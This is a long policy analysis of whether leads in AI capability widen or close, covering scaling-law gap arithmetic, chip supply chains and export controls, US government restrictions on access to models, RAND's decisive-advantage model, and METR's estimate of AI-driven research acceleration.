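Suppose two developers start with the same compute and a loss of 1 above the floor. Better chips and methods multiply the effective compute of both by 4 each year. The follower's budget stays the same. The leader also quadruples its spending on compute each year, so its effective compute grows 16-fold. After t years, the loss above the floor is:

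follower = 4^(−0.15t)

leader = 16^(−0.15t)

Because 16 is 4 squared, the leader's figure is always the square of the follower's. If the follower's figure is x, the gap is x − x². The gap is zero at the start, when x is 1, rises to a maximum of 0.25 when x is one half, and then falls towards zero as x does. The follower halves its loss above the floor every 3.3 years, so the gap is widest 3.3 years after the start.

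| Years | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 0.015 |

After ten years the leader has about a million times as much effective compute as the follower, but the performance gap between them is less than half what it was in year three. The gap shrinks because the leader has almost reached the floor and has little left to gain, while the follower is still improving.

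The leader's lead in time grows even as the difference in loss disappears. In year ten, the follower has the effective compute that the leader had in year five, so it is five years behind. In year twenty, it is ten years behind.

Gundlach and colleagues use slightly different growth rates, but the gap is still widest after about 3.3 years. The timing is sensitive to the exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057 the gap is widest after about ten years. By their main figures, a developer who kept spending what OpenAI spent on GPT-2 in 2019, perhaps $25,000 to $50,000, would have been furthest behind in the early to mid-2020s.

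They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. For the gaps in the table, the observer would need about 11 tokens after three years, 24 after ten and 170 after twenty. The gap may close sooner for people who only want to run a model. By a cautious estimate, the same money can run a model nine times larger each year.

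Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens approached the best ones on MMLU-Pro. But when the researchers compared models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

A larger problem is that two developers' models could reach similar loss and still differ in what they can do, because loss measures how well a model predicts human text. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss but were 22 points apart in capability. Gundlach and colleagues also say they don't know whether their result holds when models learn from their own attempts or from data that other models generate, which is how developers now get many of their gains.

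### Why some gaps keep growing

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (including all three researchers from the earlier paper) show that the answer also depends on how one measures performance. If a measure has an upper limit, such as a test with a maximum score of 100%, a leader and a follower that both keep improving must eventually converge.

If a measure has no upper limit, whether the gap between leader and follower closes depends on how fast the measure rises with effective compute, C. For measures that grow smoothly, the gap closes if the measure rises more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of C. The gap settles at a constant if the measure rises exactly as fast as log log C, and it grows forever if the measure rises as fast as log C. In the example above, log C grows twice as fast for the leader as for the follower, so the gap in log C widens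 by the same amount every year.

Reliability can be measured either way. When a model makes few mistakes, its error rate on a task is roughly proportional to its loss above the floor. Suppose both developers' models start by failing one task in ten. The error rates then fall in step with the losses in the table:

| Years | Follower fails | Leader fails | Gap in success rate | Gap on a logarithmic scale |
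|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0 points | 0 |
| 1 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 15 | 1.5 points | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 35 | 2.5 points | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 640 | 1.1 points | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 41,000 | 0.15 points | 1.81 |

The last column is the difference in log₁₀(1/error), which engineers call the number of nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. On this scale, the leader's advantage over the follower grows by 0.09 nines a year indefinitely. After twenty years, their success rates are almost identical, but the follower makes 64 times as many mistakes.

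Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe won't notice the difference between one mistake in 640 and one in 41,000, but a company that has the model do long jobs without supervision will. If every step of a job has to go right, a model that fails one step in 80 has an even chance of finishing a job of about 55 steps. If it fails one step in 640, it has an even chance of finishing a job of about 440 steps. These are the follower's and leader's error rates in the table after ten years, when their success rates on a single step differ by only 1.1 percentage points.

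Fogelson and colleagues make the same point by comparing two software engineers. One checks the program's code every few hours and wants it to be right, so a more expensive model adds little once the code is nearly always correct. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, and a better model always allows a longer one.

Chess engines keep getting stronger as they use more compute, so the best ones can still beat engines on cheaper hardware. But even a cheap smartphone can now defeat the human world champion. A supercomputer therefore helps someone entering a tournament against other engines, but has no advantage over the phone for someone who only wants an opponent that never loses to humans.

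A winner-takes-all contest doesn't fit this division neatly. If a government gives each contract to whichever model scores highest, a developer whose model always ranks first wins every contract, even as its lead in score approaches zero.

The choice of measure therefore affects what people conclude about today's lead. Epoch AI's index has no upper limit and rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a steadily growing advantage in compute should widen the gap in points. The gap between open-weight and closed models was about 7 points in one estimate and 8 in the next, which is much steadier than the example would predict. Real followers, unlike the one in the example, increase their budgets and copy the leaders.

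The example may also overstate how long the leader can keep increasing its spending. The leader has to quadruple its spending every year, which no company can do for twenty years unless its revenue keeps up. If customers stop paying for extra performance, the leader will buy fewer chips and the gap in compute may shrink. But the example also favors the follower, by assuming it gets every improvement in method that the leader finds. If the leader keeps some of them secret, the follower will take longer to catch up even on measures with an upper limit, though it eventually will as long as it still gets some improvements.

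Convergence can also come too late to matter, because every gap of this kind grows before it shrinks, and a lead that lasts ten years could decide a war or a market. For some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, convergence is a greater worry than the lead, because a cheap model can be dangerous without matching the best ones.

Fogelson and colleagues expect control to stay concentrated in some fields and spread in others. Similarly, they conclude that limits on chip sales only delay a country that can't buy the chips when a certain level of performance is enough. The limits can keep that country behind for as long as they work if more performance is always useful.

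## Who controls chips and access to the strongest models

Limits on chip sales can keep a country behind only if it can't make comparable chips itself or get access to them some other way. China has tried both. Its chip factories have progressed slowly because a handful of foreign companies do the hardest steps of chipmaking, but its AI developers have been good at finding American chips outside China.

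### From design to data centre

Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that factories need to print the finest circuits. Each logic die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory dies stacked so that data can move quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's HBM supply in 2026.

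The last step in making the chip is to join the parts in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory, connected by thousands of tiny wires. Server makers then put the chips into racks, often 72 to a rack, and cloud companies install the racks in data centres.

A rich company can rely less on some of these suppliers. Google designs its own chips, so it depends less on Nvidia, but it still needs outside factories and memory makers. No one can yet make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines.

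### Why these steps are hard to copy

Export rules stop China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, from buying EUV machines, so it uses older machines and prints a single layer in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030.

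Errors matter more on large chips, because one defect can ruin a whole die. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, the share of good dies is:

share of good dies = e^(−D × A)

The larger a chip die is, the more likely it is to contain a defect. Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, used logic dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950. At an invented rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason, even though they make the chip less powerful.

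Software is another obstacle. Developers have spent years adapting their programs to CUDA, Nvidia's software for running its chips, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Huawei has also relied on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

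### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equal to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). These figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents, with about one million owned by Chinese companies.

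These figures leave out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Segal's figure for China, 15% in May 2025, is three times as high, but it measures the performance of computing clusters rather than chip ownership.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five developers were using in December 2025:

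| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI probably used more computing power than Chinese companies owned in total. Its capacity grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. But it owns very little of that capacity and rents most of its chips from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon.

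Some companies that rent out chips compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and sells models that compete with Anthropic's, and SpaceX rents chips to both Anthropic and Google while its AI company competes with them. A developer that rents from several suppliers is hard to cut off, but it would struggle if the largest suppliers decided to keep their chips for themselves.

### Checking Anthropic's figures

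Anthropic cites two estimates of the American advantage in its policy paper. One is that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The other is that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Anthropic is campaigning for tighter controls, so both figures need an independent check.

The first is well supported. It matches a calculation by McGuire, a former American official at the Council on Foreign Relations, whose middle estimate for 2026 was under 3% even though he deliberately assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than most analysts expected. McGuire favours the controls too, but Epoch AI later reached a similar result from its own model of memory supplies. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million,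 equal to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100s, Huawei's output would be 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at most. According to Feith, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of American production.

The second figure, eleven times, is harder to check because Anthropic doesn't name the study behind it. In Epoch AI's ownership data, the five American companies' combined share is nearly 14 times that of all Chinese companies, while in Segal's figures the United States' share is only five times China's. Eleven is within that range, but it is a forecast of what stricter rules would achieve.

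### China's progress

Huawei is increasing its AI chip output quickly from a low base. It made about 800,000 chips in 2025 and should make about 1.5 million in 2026. But only about 240,000 of the 2026 chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese companies can supply, and the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile was more than 10 million stacks when the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to run out this year.

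Epoch AI also estimates how far behind Huawei would be if it used only Chinese-made HBM:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The total is the product of the other two rows. China's memory makers should catch up a good deal by 2028, but Nvidia's chips are improving so fast that Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

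*Escape Velocity*, from the consultancy Futurum, puts Chinese HBM one generation behind, whereas Epoch AI puts it two behind. Both estimates are about quality, and a company that can make good memory may still not make much of it.

Huawei also tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its new system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. Data moving between distant chips shares connections, so performance depends heavily on the software and the task. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well the system works.

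### What export controls have done

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. The American Action Forum notes that the United States has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines, since American rules alone can't easily cover machines from other countries.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that officials writing the early rules relied too much on limiting how fast chips could exchange data, a speed that manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after a sale. Officials also underestimated what developers could do with many weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, although the controls were supposed to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean a more advanced process).

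American policy has also loosened at times. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with about the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026) estimates that the resulting rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. That many H200s would roughly double the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

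### Whether controls preserve a lead or speed up substitutes

McGuire argues that the controls work because computing power is the one input to AI in which the United States is clearly ahead. American cloud companies are investing seven times as much in data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he attributes the difference mainly to China's shortage of chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after launching Kimi K3 because it lacked capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

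The opposing argument is that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, giving Huawei money to improve its chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) accept that the controls cause short-term shortages but say they give Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own chips. The shift to Huawei has already happened to some extent, with Huawei overtaking Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China after official Nvidia exports paused in 2025. Epoch AI describes how the process could continue as Chinese developers run more of their work on Huawei's chips, find faults and help Huawei fix them.

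The Chinese government is helping too. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a network that pools computing power across the country, and a leading group that directs research money to technologies where China depends on foreigners. Kyle Chan told a U.S. House committee that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

It is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls began. China has itself restricted imports of some Nvidia chips, which McGuire considers a negotiating tactic. Beijing can protect Huawei's market whether or not Washington allows sales.

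Banning chip exports gives Huawei more customers, but banning exports of chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. So far the shortage of machines and memory has mattered more than the extra demand, and Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that this will continue until at least 2030. Critics of the controls could still be right about the 2030s, when China may have its own EUV machines and many developers used to Huawei's software.

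### The November 2026 rule on remote use

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent it in another country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the American government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented others abroad.

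A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

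The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is about 750 H100s, or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which would fill three or four racks. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so splitting a project between a few small data centres wouldn't get around the rule. Linked data centres also count as one.

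The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule's effect will depend largely on how carefully exporters and data centres check who their customers are.

Nvidia had begun to limit these rentals before the rule came out. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia set its partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business.

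Moonshot reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

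Slower releases would lengthen Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot released a major model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest one would be six months old on average instead of three, adding three months to the average lag. The lag would grow further if Moonshot also had fewer chips for training and experiments. But the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, and Moonshot might still get licences, smuggled chips or more chips from Huawei.

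### Who decides who can use a model

Governments and companies can also withhold the models themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and so chose which organisations could use it to protect themselves first. One partner, the developer of Firefox, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

Two months later, the government took control of access. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models and ruled out compulsory licences. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. In practice, Americans lost access too. Anthropic could offer the models again from 1 July,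 after 19 days (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said that officials had asked for the limit. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The decision to limit the release was formally OpenAI's, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that a request backed by such a threat is voluntary in name only.

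The Center for American Progress, on the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, make much the same criticism, the latter in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Axios describes a "shadow AI policy" in which officials deal with one company at a time without clear rules. The administration finished its testing framework in August but didn't publish it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share those models with other governments.

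The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy, which would let a president hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's for political or financial reasons. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) includes one reaction that the episode shows the need for a more stable regulatory system.

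The US government can block a model but still needs companies to build one. Segal reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran. Segal argues that the Communist Party is clearly in command in China, even though its interests sometimes differ from those of technology companies.

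Foreign customers had the least control. They lost and regained access to Fable 5 through decisions in Washington in which they had no say.

### What open-weight release changes

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off the market because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can withdraw the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can then help only at certain chokepoints. According to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Supreme Court rulings have also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The November rule also abolished the export-control category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created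 in January 2025.

Open-weight releases limit how long anyone can withhold an ability. Less than five months after the Commerce Department blocked Mythos 5, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it in the British security tests. A government can therefore keep such an ability from foreigners for a few months at most, unless it can also slow the developers of open-weight models.

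Chip owners keep some control even then. A company that wants to offer Kimi K3.1 Pro to millions of customers would most likely have to rent chips from an American cloud company, which could refuse.

The supply of strong open-weight models could also shrink. Anthropic reported in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping more of their best models private, though Moonshot has since published Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

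## Whether AI that does AI research widens a lead

A company that keeps its strongest model private can still use it to build the next one. If that model speeds up research, the company gets an even better model sooner, which can speed up research further. Bostrom and Kokotajlo use this feedback loop to explain how a small lead could become decisive.

AI that does AI research widens a lead only if it helps the leader more than its rivals. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead on Epoch AI's index and both companies improve by 14 points a year. If AI doubles the pace of both, the gap stays at 10 points, but the follower needs about four months to reach the leader's present level instead of almost nine. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the gap grows to 24 points in a year. If the follower gets the same speed-up six months after the leader, the gap grows to 17 points and stays there.

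For a gap to keep growing, the leader has to keep getting more research help from AI than the follower does. It might, if it has better private models or more chips to run them on. But a follower that can use the leader's model gets much of the same help, which is Whitfill's point about access.

### The RAND model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, works out when such a lead would keep growing. He defines this advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't restore the balance. It concerns income, unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and Sytsma leaves open whether a country that far ahead could also dominate others by force.

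The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can fully replace human labour. T is the gap in the quality of their technology, D is the gap in how widely they use AI, and H is the gap in the hardware that runs it. Y is the resulting gap in income. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold.

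In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in T = head start + λ_T × T + β × (D or H, whichever is smaller)

change in D = head start + ρ × T + λ_D × D − τ × (D − H, if D is larger)

change in H = head start + μ × Y + λ_H × H

The leader begins with head starts, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation, which last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. Each λ measures how a gap affects its own growth. If λ is negative, the follower gradually catches up, and at −0.14 the gap halves in about five years. If λ_T is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research enough that the technology gap widens by itself.

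The other constants link the gaps. β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, ρ is how much its use of AI widens as its technology improves, and μ is how much of a lead in income turns into a lead in hardware. τ limits the leader's use of AI when it wants to use more than its hardware can run.

### How a lead can grow without self-improving AI

Suppose hardware is plentiful, the head start is over, and each gap would fade if left alone. The lead can still grow if technology and use reinforce each other strongly enough. The condition is:

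β × ρ > λ_T × λ_D

The left side is the product of the two cross-feedbacks, and the right side is the product of the two fading rates.

In a case that Sytsma calls the development flywheel, β and ρ are both 0.9, and the technology gap and the gap in use both fade at 0.2 a year. If the technology gap stayed at T, the gap in use would settle where its growth and fading balance, at 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, times T. A gap in use of that size would add 0.9 × 4.5T, or about 4T, to the technology gap each year, while fading would remove only 0.2T. The lead grows because the product of β and ρ, 0.81, is larger than the product of the two fading rates, 0.04.

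In his "scaling wall" case, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both gaps fade at 0.25 a year. The gap in use would settle at 0.4T and add 0.02T a year to the technology gap, while fading would remove 0.25T a year. The two economies converge because βρ, at 0.005, is smaller than the product of the two fading rates, 0.0625.

Sytsma also has a "stable gap" case, with moderate feedback and a shortage of hardware. If investment responds quickly to profits, his equations imply these long-run rates:

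| Case | β × ρ | λ_T × λ_D | Gap with plentiful hardware | Gap with scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Doubles every year | Doubles every 4.5 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Doubles every 5 years | Halves every 32 years |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Halves every 4 years | Halves every 3 years |

Scarce hardware slows the feedback loop but doesn't stop it, because the leader spends its higher income on more hardware, learns from using it, and earns still more. Sytsma calls this a hardware-reinvestment loop. In the stable-gap case, the same shortage makes a growing lead shrink instead, but too slowly for most people to notice.

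The flywheel works only if using AI improves a leader's technology implausibly strongly. If β is 0.9, a leader that uses AI twice as much as its rival improves its relative technology by almost 90% in one year. Having far more users didn't keep OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has evidence for the size of β or ρ in an economy with AI this capable, so he tries every value from 0 to 1.

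### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for the constants. The two economies converged in about 20% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio in 20 years.

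In the remaining runs, the lead was growing slowly. After 20 years, the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average. That would matter in a military rivalry, but income gaps between many countries are already larger.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the economies converged. When investment responded quickly, 45.8% of runs reached a 100-fold gap with a three-month head start, and 62.0% did with a two-year one.

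Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λ_T. These runs took about ten years on average to reach it. Nearly all the others reached it through the hardware-reinvestment loop and took longer. Only two of the 4,000 runs reached it through the development flywheel alone, because a hardware shortage usually limited wider use of AI first.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could stop the leader by acting once the income gap reached fivefold. The stronger of his two policies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's supply of chips and equipment and slows its research. Today, by contrast, the United States is ahead and restricts China's supplies.

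| | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a 100-fold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share of these that strong denial averted | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Average delay in the rest | 1.3 years | 6.9 years |

Acting earlier helps the follower. According to Sytsma, strong denial averts about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps that occur with self-reinforcing technology if the follower starts early enough. The milder policy of persuading other countries not to buy the leader's AI averts fewer than 1% of those gaps if it starts when the lead reaches fivefold. Even in its strongest form, it averts 19.3% of the 100-fold gaps that occur without self-reinforcing technology.

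### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

Sytsma draws λ_T evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive and assume self-reinforcing technology. With plentiful hardware, every one of those runs must diverge because λ_D is always negative. That makes λ_T × λ_D negative, so β × ρ, which can't be negative, is always larger.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should therefore have had self-reinforcing technology, and 78% of them reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI research reinforces a lead in this way should expect a 100-fold gap about 20% of the time instead of 50%, or about 5% of the time if they think there is no chance.

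Sytsma presents the runs as a range of possibilities, not a forecast, so the finding that 96% of the extreme gaps involve self-reinforcing technology isn't evidence that such technology is likely.

Late denial also has a weak effect partly because the policy Sytsma tested is small. Even its strong form lowers λ_T by only 0.06, so if λ_T is drawn evenly from 0 to 0.50, it stays positive after the reduction 88% of the time. A government that could slow its rival's research by more would do better than 11.5%, though Sytsma is probably right that this would be hard to do late.

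The upper limit of 0.50 comes from this calculation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

AI software currently grows by 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, and it might grow 4 times faster once AI does the research. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of an economy's technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others copy its advances.

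The calculation gives how much further ahead the leader's technology would move each year, but in the model λ_T multiplies the existing gap, T. The two agree only when T is 1, a lead of about 2.7 times. For larger leads, the model makes the gap grow much faster than the calculation supports.

A fixed advantage of 0.53 a year would still produce a 100-fold technology gap in under nine years, so this correction alone doesn't remove the danger. But the calculation also assumes that only the leader automates AI research. If the follower automated its own research after a year or two, the advantage would disappear and the gap would stop growing. In Sytsma's runs, λ_T stays constant for all 20 years unless somebody intervenes.

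### Whether software can speed itself up without more chips

The calculation uses estimates from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Sytsma, they find that recent software improvements have doubled effective compute about every six months. If AI took over the research, progress could plausibly become three to six times as fast, with a doubling every one to two months.

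Software improvements could drive this process without new chips, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose the amount of research that AI can do doubles in six months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes four and a half months and the third takes a little over three. If each needs three times as much, the second takes nine months and progress slows down.

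The main objection is that AI systems that do research, like human researchers, need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) compares this to Los Alamos, saying that physicists who thought twice as fast wouldn't have halved the time it took to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet programme supports this, since it had the American design and still had to wait for plutonium.

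Under Greenblatt's formula for the rate of progress, doubling the pace with the same computing power for experiments takes about 3.5 times as much research labour. A threefold speed-up takes about 7 times as much, and a sixfold one about 26 times. AI might supply that much labour, but the formula may overstate the resulting speed-up because it puts no limit on how far extra labour can make up for missing experiments. If a laboratory's chips are already in constant use, additional ideas may just have to wait to be tested.

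A shortage of chips limits how fast anyone can make progress, but it can also make an advantage in chips matter more. When people do the research, nine times as much computing power makes progress about 2.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, because the number of researchers stays the same. When AI does all the research, nine times as much computing power can run nine times as many AI researchers and experiments, so progress is nine times as fast.

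In Parrack's figures, the United States has roughly nine times as many chips as China. American companies divide those chips among themselves, so a ninefold difference in the pace of AI research is an upper limit. Still, having few chips would put a country at a greater disadvantage if AI did the research than if humans did.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is already speeding up research comes from a METR study of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

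METR concluded in November that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

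Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but METR staff didn't test those models freely and had to rely largely on the company's own results.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would account for about 80 percentage points of that 100% increase, and everything else for about 20. METR is unsure of this figure and thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

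Anthropic removed evidence from the published assessment, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was still able to report that it found nothing obvious to prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is the part of the assessment that matters most to whether a lead grows, but outsiders cannot check the analysis behind it. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

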